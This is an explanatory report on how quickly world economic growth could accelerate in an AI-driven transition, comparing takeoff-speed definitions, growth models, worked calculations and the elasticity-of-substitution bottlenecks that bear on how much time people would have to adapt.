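# How fast economic growth can accelerate in a technological transition, and what that means for adaptation

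## Growth rates, doubling times and what counts as a fast transition

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces, after removing the effect of inflation. The world economy currently grows by about 3% a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

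Some economists and AI researchers think that a technological transition could make this figure much higher. They mean a change on the scale of the spread of farming or industrialisation, after which the whole economy grows at a different rate, and the usual candidate is AI that can do most of the work people now do. Growth reaches 30% or even 100% a year in some of their models and barely changes in others. They also disagree about whether the acceleration would take months, years or generations, which matters because workers, firms, courts and governments all need time to adjust.

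### Output, its growth rate and growth acceleration

Much confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish three quantities: the level of output (how much the economy produces in a year), the growth rate (the percentage by which inflation-adjusted output rises in a year) and growth acceleration (a rise in the growth rate itself). In a savings account, the balance corresponds to the level, the interest rate to the growth rate, and a rise in the interest rate to growth acceleration. An account that pays a fixed 3% earns more money every year because its balance grows, but its interest rate stays the same.

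An economy that grew by 30% every year for a century would have extremely fast growth but no acceleration. One whose growth rose gradually from 1% to 3% over the same century would have slow growth throughout, even though its growth rate tripled. A technology can also raise the level of output without changing the long-run growth rate. Suppose a new machine makes the economy 20% richer than it would otherwise have been, and firms take ten years to install it everywhere. Growth runs a little under two percentage points higher for those ten years and then returns to its previous rate, while the 20% gain in output remains.

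Percentages give a poor feel for how quickly all this compounds, so people who write about very fast growth often use the doubling time, the number of years that output takes to double at a given growth rate. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year (0.03 for 3%), then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1+*g*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1+*g*)

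| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well in the top rows but poorly in the bottom ones, where it gives 0.7 years for 100% growth instead of one year.

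Ten years of 3% growth raises world output by about a third, which is roughly what people alive today are used to. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by about 14, an increase that would take almost ninety years at 3%.

### Gross world product and the 30% threshold

World output is usually measured by gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up every country's output, which requires converting many currencies into one. They can use market exchange rates or rates that correct for how much a unit of money buys locally. The second method gives more weight to poorer countries. The choice slightly affects the measured growth rate, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table of its projections at market exchange rate weights.

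Professional forecasters reasonably care about differences of this size. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put world growth at 3.0% for the year, so the October figure was a revision of one tenth of a percentage point, and the OECD raised its forecast by three tenths between September and December. The dispute about technological transitions concerns a possible change in growth rates by a factor of ten or more, so the choice of exchange rates will not settle it.

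Researchers call that larger change explosive growth, and conventionally set the threshold at 30% a year. Tom Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report on whether AI could cause such growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened it by requiring gross world product in a year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes recoveries from disasters, when economies can grow very quickly. If a war or a pandemic cut world output from a record 100 to 70, and it rebounded to 95 the next year, output would have grown by 36% but would still be below its earlier peak. The rebound wouldn't count as explosive growth unless output exceeded 130.

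The definition also requires that output be measured as statistical agencies would record it if they worked at least as well as those in today's richest economies and properly allowed for new kinds of product. This condition is meant to keep the definition tied to real statistics. It also means that a world transformed in ways such agencies fail to capture would not qualify, even if it looked very strange to the people in it.

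The 30% threshold is a convention, popular because it is about ten times the present growth rate. Nothing special happens to an economy as growth passes from 29% to 31%. The threshold also doesn't measure how quickly growth accelerates. An economy that took three centuries to reach 30% and one that took eighteen months would both meet the definition, but workers and courts would have far less time to adapt in the second.

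### Two ways of measuring the speed of a takeoff

AI researchers call the transition a takeoff. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes it as roughly AI's change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for when it has happened are generally ambiguous. Two widely used definitions of takeoff speed measure different things.

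The older definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is based on how long a machine takes to get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond ours. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, gives his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The guide also gives the equation behind them, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to make the system smarter). The equation does not include economic output. Bostrom's definition is about how quickly a machine improves, and it treats economic effects only as a consequence.

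Like Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord classify takeoffs by how long they last, but for them a fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by theirs. They also allow a different endpoint for the takeoff, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

The second definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the blog post *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he proposed classifying takeoffs by the order in which doublings of world output arrive. A takeoff is slow, in his sense, if a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. In terms of growth rates, four years averaging 19% a year should come before any single year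 of 100%, and eight years averaging 9% before any two years averaging 41%.

The eight-year condition excludes some abrupt accelerations that the four-year condition allows. Suppose growth runs at 3% for three years, jumps to 85% in the fourth and reaches 100% in the fifth. This path passes the four-year test because output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, even though nearly all of that growth comes in the fourth. It fails the eight-year test badly, because eight years at 3% raise output by only 27%.

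The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly AI's effect on the world increases. Bostrom defines the first and Christiano the second, which partly explains why their definitions differ so much. An advantage of measuring impact is that statistical agencies already publish the data, though some critics doubt that economic output would give much warning.

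### How a slow takeoff can be over in ten years

The two definitions can put opposite labels on the same events. Here is an invented path, in which growth has been running at 3% and then rises by something like two fifths of itself every year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 24% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
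| Output at year's end (start = 1) | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.61 | 3.92 | 6.66 | 13.3 |

Output more than doubles across years 4 to 7, and no single year brings a doubling until year 10, so the path passes Christiano's four-year test. It also passes the eight-year test, because output doubles over the eight years ending with year 6 (counting two ordinary years before the table begins), and the first two-year doubling comes in years 7 and 8. The path is therefore a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though it goes from ordinary growth to an annual doubling of output in about the time many countries need to plan and build a railway line. If machines went from human level to superintelligence within the same decade, the takeoff would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

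The confusion comes partly from the word "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that most people take the word to describe calendar time, when here it means smooth or continuous. Its author weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be faster in calendar time.

A takeoff could also stretch over decades of steady technical progress and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster, but it starts so small that for a long time its growth hardly shows in the total. By the time it does, AI is close to driving the whole economy, so world output goes from normal growth to a one-year doubling with little in between.

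Whether this would happen depends on how fast AI output grows. In one case worked out in a reply to the essay, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about one eightieth of human output. Over those four years the total nearly doubled from AI growth alone, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling, so the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling.

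The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of AI output, though. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, and human output still grows at 3%, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has risen by about a quarter in the preceding four years, so there has been no four-year doubling. The technology advances just as continuously in this case, so smooth progress in AI is compatible with an abrupt break in the growth of the world economy if AI output multiplies fast enough.

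### What people who must adapt need to know

People who prefer a slow takeoff usually argue that it would allow more time to adapt. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* attributes to Bostrom the view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have long enough to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Teaching material from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, similarly calls time to adapt and respond the key advantage of slow takeoff. But its example is output growing at 10–30% a year before accelerating further, which means the world economy doubles every 2.6 to 7.3 years. A few years is much less obviously enough time to rewrite laws and retrain workforces than decades or centuries. Calling both timescales "slow" makes it easy to assume that the shorter one is as safe as the longer one.

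A student who began a four-year degree at the start of year 7 in the table above would graduate into an economy about seven times as large as the one in which she enrolled. At 3% growth, it would be 13% larger. The degree takes four years in both cases. Much adaptation also has an adjustment lag (the time between a change and a working response to it) that is fixed in calendar years, whereas Christiano's test compares one doubling with the next.

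The question therefore has two parts, which need separate answers. The first is how fast the world economy's growth rate can rise, given what economic theory, the historical record and the physical limits on production suggest. The second is whether a gradual rise helps people and institutions adapt much if growth still reaches a very high rate.

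## Growth theory: how feedback and a fast-growing sector raise the growth rate

Economists model growth by describing how an economy combines labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology to produce output. The models behind most long-range projections of world output take population and technological progress as given, so growth in them cannot accelerate much. Growth accelerates in models where output affects its own inputs, or where one sector grows much faster than the rest. Either mechanism can raise growth from 3% to 30% a year. Feedback that starts from today's growth rate usually takes decades to do this, whereas a fast-growing sector may take only a few years.

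### Why growth accelerated until about 1880

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because an economy can invest part of what it produces, but capital alone cannot sustain growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops to a fixed number of people, who get more done at first but eventually have no one left to use another laptop.

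Ideas differ from workers and machines because any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once. If a country doubled its workers and factories, it could double its output using its existing designs. If it also had better designs, its output would more than double. So when an economy can increase its labour, capital and technology together, its output rises more than proportionally, and its growth can speed up.

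For most of history, labour could accumulate too, because more food let the population grow. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. In the estimates Davidson uses, growth in world output passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the older figures are very uncertain.

From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output now meant richer and better-educated people instead of more people, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year.

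A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this probably wasn't the main cause. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed difficulty of research if population had kept responding to output. The demographic transition would also have ended the acceleration even if research had been much easier. This evidence comes from one family of models, and he accepts that the question remains open.

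If falling birth rates broke the feedback loop, machines that could do all human work would restore it. Higher output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Building AI systems also takes much less time than raising workers.

### The condition for acceleration

Restoring the loop does not guarantee that growth accelerates, because ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economic models, show which force wins in a simple case. Output *Y* depends on technology *A* and capital *K*, where capital includes any AI systems that do people's work, and the human population stays fixed:

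*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α*

Here *α* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If AI does the research, technology improves at a rate proportional to

*K*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* measures how much faster research goes with more resources, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If capital stays in proportion to output, then *K* is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−*α*)). Putting this into the expression for research makes the growth rate of technology proportional to *A*^(*λ*/(1−*α*) − *β*). Growth therefore speeds up as technology advances if that exponent is positive, which we can rearrange as

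*α* + *λ*/*β* > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same condition. They take *λ*/*β* to be about 0.32, an estimate for the whole US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if *α* exceeds 0.68. Capital now receives about a third of income, which suggests that *α* is about 0.33 and *α* + *λ*/*β* is about 0.65, well below one. If machines could replace workers in every job, only land and other natural resources would remain fixed. Those receive less than 5% of income, so *α* would be about 0.95 and the sum about 1.27.

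If the sum were exactly one, growth would be constant. Davidson finds it implausible that such an exact balance explains the steady growth since 1900. He thinks it about 75% likely that growth was sustained by a rising population, and with it a rising number of researchers. Population growth is now slowing, so without advanced AI he expects economic growth to slow too.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth more dependably than automating research. If machines can build machines without human help, output can grow exponentially even with fixed technology, and better technology then makes the machines multiply faster. Automating research alone, while production still needs people, accelerates growth indefinitely only if *λ*/*β* exceeds one. At an economy-wide value of one third, it would only raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population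 growth rate to half of it. Growth could still surge before settling at that rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

The ratio also varies by field. Trammell and Korinek put it above one for AI software and at about five for computer chips, whose efficiency has grown some five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them. These estimates support the idea of an AI research feedback loop, in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. But they ignore help from other industries and inputs other than researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if computing power is an essential input that extra researchers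 can't replace, research effort has a ceiling. Software progress then explodes only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which the paper considers fairly implausible.

### How many years feedback needs

Growth whose rate rises with the level of output is called hyperbolic growth. Its simplest form is

*g* = *sY*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate, *s* is a constant and *B* measures the strength of the feedback. With *B* = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. With *B* = 0.5, output must quadruple to do the same.

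The timing follows in two steps. Output grows at rate *g*, so the growth rate itself grows at rate *Bg*, which gives d*g*/d*t* = *Bg*². This means that 1/*g* falls by *B* every year. The number of years needed to go from growth rate *g*₁ to growth rate *g*₂ is therefore

(1/*B*) × (1/*g*₁ − 1/*g*₂)

The rates here compound continuously, so a growth rate of 69% is enough to double output in a year. We calculated the figures in the table from the formula, and they are not forecasts.

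| Strength of feedback (*B*) | Years from 3% to 30% | Further years until growth is fast enough to double output in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 |

An economy with *B* = 1 takes thirty years to reach 30% growth and only two more to start doubling every year. Taken literally, the equation implies that output becomes infinite less than a year and a half later. Critics treat this as a reason to reject such models. Davidson replies that every model holds only under certain conditions, and that this one would stop holding before output became infinite, for instance when the economy reached physical limits.

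A purely hyperbolic path also usually counts as a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before, so with *B* = 1 a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year and then a one-year doubling. By this report's calculation, the path passes both his four-year and his eight-year test if *B* is at most 2. But with *B* = 1, output rises eightfold over those three doublings, which take seven years.

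In the model above, *B* equals *λ* − *β*(1−*α*), which comes to 0.85*λ* if *α* is 0.95 and *λ*/*β* is one third. But Trammell and Korinek point out that the research data can be used to estimate only the ratio *λ*/*β*, not whether both numbers are high or both low. If *λ* is 1, feedback takes about 35 years to raise growth from 3% to 30%, and if *λ* is 0.1 it takes about 350 (own calculation). So the evidence that growth would accelerate at all leaves the speed almost entirely uncertain.

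The starting growth rate matters as much as *B*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same equation to AI software under full automation of AI research, with a feedback strength of 0.39 and a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months. The growth rate of software quality rises tenfold in about a year and a half. With the same feedback strength, world economic growth would take 77 years to rise from 3% to 30% (own calculation), because it starts far lower.

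That result depends on *λ*/*β* being above one for AI software. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows as research accumulates if the ratio is below one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work an estimate of the corresponding condition that includes wider economic feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that these equations often describe AI needing less compute to run, which gives more AI labour from the same chips, and leave out AI getting more intelligent. Faster software progress also raises world output only to the extent that the rest of the economy can use it.

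### Fast growth from cheap machine workers

Growth can also jump without any feedback through ideas. If AI lets investment buy unlimited labour as well as equipment, the same pace of technological progress produces much faster growth. In the simple model where capital stays proportional to output, long-run growth equals technology growth divided by (1−*α*). Raising *α* from 0.33 to 0.95 therefore raises long-run growth about thirteenfold (own calculation), from 3% to about 40% once enough capital has accumulated.

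*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) presents an early model of this effect. It makes cautious assumptions, including diminishing returns to all inputs together and technological progress that does not respond to growth. Computer prices halve every two years throughout. While computers only assist workers, their falling price affects 2% of production and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers can do people's jobs, the same fall in price affects 27% of production. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

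In this basic version, growth settles at the new rate and does not keep accelerating. If some jobs stay exclusively human and keep a 5% share, output doubles every 27 months instead. Hanson also estimated that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, if people's advantage over computers differed by a factor of three between those points and output per person grew by 22% a year.

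Such models can be sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. In one variation, Hanson let technology improve with production experience. Lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The model's precise output therefore deserves little trust, although the direction of the effect may still be right.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with constant technology and hardware prices, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI equivalent of one worker costs about $15,000 to build and the economy saves at least 20% of its income. Many Western countries have saved that much. However, the cost estimate assumes software as efficient as the human brain and leaves out robot bodies. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which is at the upper end of the estimates they use, growth that fast looks unlikely at the hardware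 prices of the time.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a one-off gain. In one case, AI does 90% of tasks in practically unlimited quantity, the other 10% limit output only moderately, and output eventually rises a hundredfold. If that rise takes ten years, output grows 58% a year, and growth averages 30% or more only if the rise takes less than about 18 years (own calculation). They regard this argument as weaker than their others because the rollout could take longer. The argument also depends heavily on how strictly the remaining tasks limit output.

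### A fast sector inside a slow economy

When an economy consists of a fast-growing AI part and a slow remainder, total growth is the average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output:

total growth = (fast share × fast growth) + (slow share × slow growth)

This average rises over time even if neither part accelerates, because the fast part takes up more and more of the total. The ratio of fast output to slow output grows at the difference between their continuous growth rates. When the fast sector's share goes from 10% to 90%, that ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The logarithm of 81 is 4.4, so the change takes

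4.4 / (difference in continuous growth rates)

years. If the slow part grows by 3% a year, this comes to about 6.6 years when the fast part doubles annually and 4.1 years when it triples (own calculation). The next table shows the case of annual doubling.

| Fast sector's share of output | Total growth over the next year, at that share | Years since the share was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0 |
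| 10% | 13% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 52% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 90% | 10.2 |

The fast-growing sector would have little noticeable effect on total output until its share of output passed a few per cent. Within about a decade of that point, the economy would be doubling almost every year.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham imagines 100 million AI systems in the United States, each able to do any task a person can do, with their number doubling every year. Combined with 165 million human workers, they would make the total workforce grow by 38% in the first year, 55% in the second and 71% in the third (own calculation). If labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by 59% before any capital is added. Cunningham expects capital to catch up, so that output soon doubles roughly every year.

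He then tests the objection that firms take decades to adopt new technology. Suppose actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its starting level after five years, so 3.5% of the gap is already about as large as the original economy. On these assumptions, actual output would settle at about 5% of its potential but would eventually double almost every year (own calculation). The weak point is the fixed percentage, which implies that firms install about twice as much new technology each year as the year before, however few people there are to plan, approve and supervise the work.

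The earlier examples of AI output tripling or growing tenfold are cases of a general rule for locating Christiano's border between slow and fast takeoff. If human output is constant and AI output multiplies by *m* every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output is 1/(*m*−2) times human output. We then calculate how much the total grows over the four years before that point.

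| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the preceding four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1/8 | 12% |

Tripling is almost exactly the border. Without any growth in human output, it narrowly fails to produce a four-year doubling in time.

Christiano's eight-year test is much stricter here. If AI output triples every year, the first two-year doubling begins when AI output is a seventh of human output, and total output has grown by 14% in the preceding eight years. If human output is constant, AI output can grow by at most about 72% a year and still pass the test (own calculation).

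Simple addition leaves out ways in which people and machines make each other more productive. The person who proposed the tripling example, in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, expects these effects to raise output earlier and make the takeoff slower. They also expect growth in AI to slow because researchers need computers and large experiments as well as more AI labour. But the takeoff might be faster if AI systems work mostly on AI research, where relatively few people work now, because they could speed up progress there while still contributing little to total output. The same person put the chance of a fast takeoff by the four-year test at 40–50%, with most of that probability close to the border between slow and fast.

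### The main counterarguments

The share calculation assumes that AI output keeps its value as it becomes abundant. If every product also needs some task that AI does badly, that task limits total growth.

The pace of research may also be limited. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. In these models, adding AI researchers moves technological progress towards a maximum rate but not past it, unless better technology also raises the maximum. In other models, incentives limit research because an inventor earns profits only until a better invention arrives. If inventions came ever faster, paying for them would stop being worthwhile.

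Governments might also prevent explosive growth, for example by restricting large training runs or barring unsupervised AI from hospitals and courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions could hold growth back for several decades, because the gains from AI would be enormous and countries would compete for them. They compare the restrictions to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government repealed them. This history shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments can slow the use of AI at home. Even a few years' delay would matter to people who have to adapt.

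Davidson considers a broader objection, that an economy run by humans may be unable to grow by 30% a year, whatever the technology. He replies that China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, that some businesses grow by 30%, and that AI workers could run much faster than people. But China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a fast-growing business can draw workers and supplies from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

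He gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Erdil and Besiroglu see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They and he don't estimate probabilities for how many years growth would take to rise from 3% to 30%.

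## Growth theory: how essential slow tasks hold growth back

A fast-growing sector does not always come to make up most of the economy. Tractors and combine harvesters let each farmer produce far more, but people didn't want to eat many times as much, so farming's share of the economy shrank. If the same happened to AI, its share of the economy might never climb from 1% to 90%, however fast its output grew.

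### When every task is essential

Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about *σ*% more of it relative to the other. When *σ* is above one, they spend a larger share of their money on the task that became cheaper. When *σ* is below one, the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, so spending shifts towards the task that did not improve.

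Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, design (*X*₁) and construction (*X*₂). If *σ* is 0.5, a standard formula for total output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂)

Design and construction both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then raises design a thousandfold while construction stays the same, and output rises to 1.998. Even infinite design would raise it only to 2. Without construction, output would be zero regardless of the amount of design, and every task is essential in this sense when *σ* is below one. Construction is the weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output.

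The result changes completely with *σ* (own calculation):

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output after design rises a thousandfold | Design's share of spending (start = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | 97% |

The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the two tasks began with equal numbers of workers, and designers could become builders without any loss of skill, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would reach about 3.8 instead of 2, because people would move to the work that machines can't do.

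### Cost disease and steady growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect known as cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined this with a model in which people do each task until machines can take it over. As machines take over more tasks, the automated share of the economy grows. But machines also accumulate, which makes their products cheaper and reduces that share.

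In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet economic growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. Growth continues because a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. This may explain why growth has not accelerated sharply despite two centuries of automation. However, the result depends on automation being the only form of technological progress. When existing machines also improve, growth or capital's share of income generally rises over time.

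If machines do all production and all research, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell points this out in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of published reviews of the work, and thinks it could have been the headline result. So weak links don't rule out explosive growth in theory, but they make it depend on automating the last few tasks.

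### What automation has contributed since 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, preliminary draft, March 2026) uses a similar model to measure how much automation has mattered in the United States. In the model, either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

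They express this as

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain. The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and progress from other sources. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline is −0.1% a year, capital's average share is 0.35, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the actual productivity growth rate of 1.2% a year.

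Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had used them only for tasks already automated by then. At least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements in machines would barely have affected total output.

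This result depends on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated. Its answers put the automated share at a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the measured advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little evidence remains that automation drove growth. The result also depends on the assumed elasticity, since the lost share of productivity growth is 57% if *σ* is 0.1 and 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The 87% figure reasonably illustrates how weak links work, but it isn't a precise measurement.

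### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that some output is spent on research. Research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the first projection, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

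In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. These dates aren't a forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the rate in the first projection. The duration is more useful, since income still takes about forty years to become infinite after the whole economy has begun to behave like the computer industry.

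Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which they approximate as

(improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)) / initial growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the result is above one. The result is about one at the 1.7% automation rate of private business and about two at the 4% rate of computers. These figures assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, output initially grows by 3% and *σ* is 0.3.

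The first projection is therefore very close to the threshold for explosive growth. If *σ* were 0.5, the same formula would give 1.3, and growth would explode even if automation continued at its past rate (own calculation). The formula for hyperbolic growth suggests that the explosion would still take more than a century. So a different elasticity could reverse the very long-run prediction without much changing the prediction for the next few decades.

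### How well economists know the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found that value for substitution between capital and labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper bounds on substitution between tasks, because the measured response to prices includes firms automating more tasks.

Computers provide further evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this if the elasticity were below one.

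But the potential gain varies widely across the plausible range of *σ*. Suppose AI did half of all human work, accounting for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise by just under a fifth if *σ* is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5 and by nearly 240% if it is 0.75. The formula leaves out retraining. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the gain with *σ* at 0.3 would be about 48% (own calculation).

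Another problem is that researchers estimate the elasticity from fairly modest changes in prices and quantities, but these models apply it to tasks that become thousands of times more productive. If a scarce task became expensive enough, buyers and firms might find ways around it, or they might run out of alternatives. We can't tell which from existing data. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends, have argued that limits of this kind are overrated.

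### Why acceleration can be slow and then abrupt

In the two-task example, a thousandfold improvement in design doubled output, from 1 to about 2. If robots then improved construction a thousandfold as well, output would rise about 500-fold, to 1,000. If each improvement took ten years, output would grow by an average of 7% a year in the first decade and 86% a year in the second (own calculation).

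The timing within the first decade makes the acceleration even harder to see coming. Output rises by a third when design first doubles, and is 60% above its starting point once design has quadrupled, so most of the gain arrives early. Over the last four years of the decade, output grows by only 1.5% in total. Then construction starts to improve, and output almost doubles in a single year. Someone watching only economic growth would conclude that AI had little more to add, just before the fastest growth in history. This is close to the opposite of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though the technology improves at a steady pace.

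A real economy has thousands of tasks, and machines would take them over at different times, which should smooth the path of growth considerably. Even so, an acceleration may come with little warning. Jones and Tonetti run three versions of their first projection. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people always do the last 3% of tasks, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth looks the same in all three for 75 years. It then explodes in the version with complete automation, and eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in the version where people keep 3% of tasks.

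Under the computer-industry projection, there would be much more warning, because growth of 6% and then 10% would be obvious decades before the explosion. Output growth is therefore a good warning sign if machines take over tasks steadily across the economy, but not if a few tasks that are slow to automate hold everything else back. Then it would be more useful to track which essential tasks still need people and how quickly that list is shrinking.

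### Which tasks are really bottlenecks

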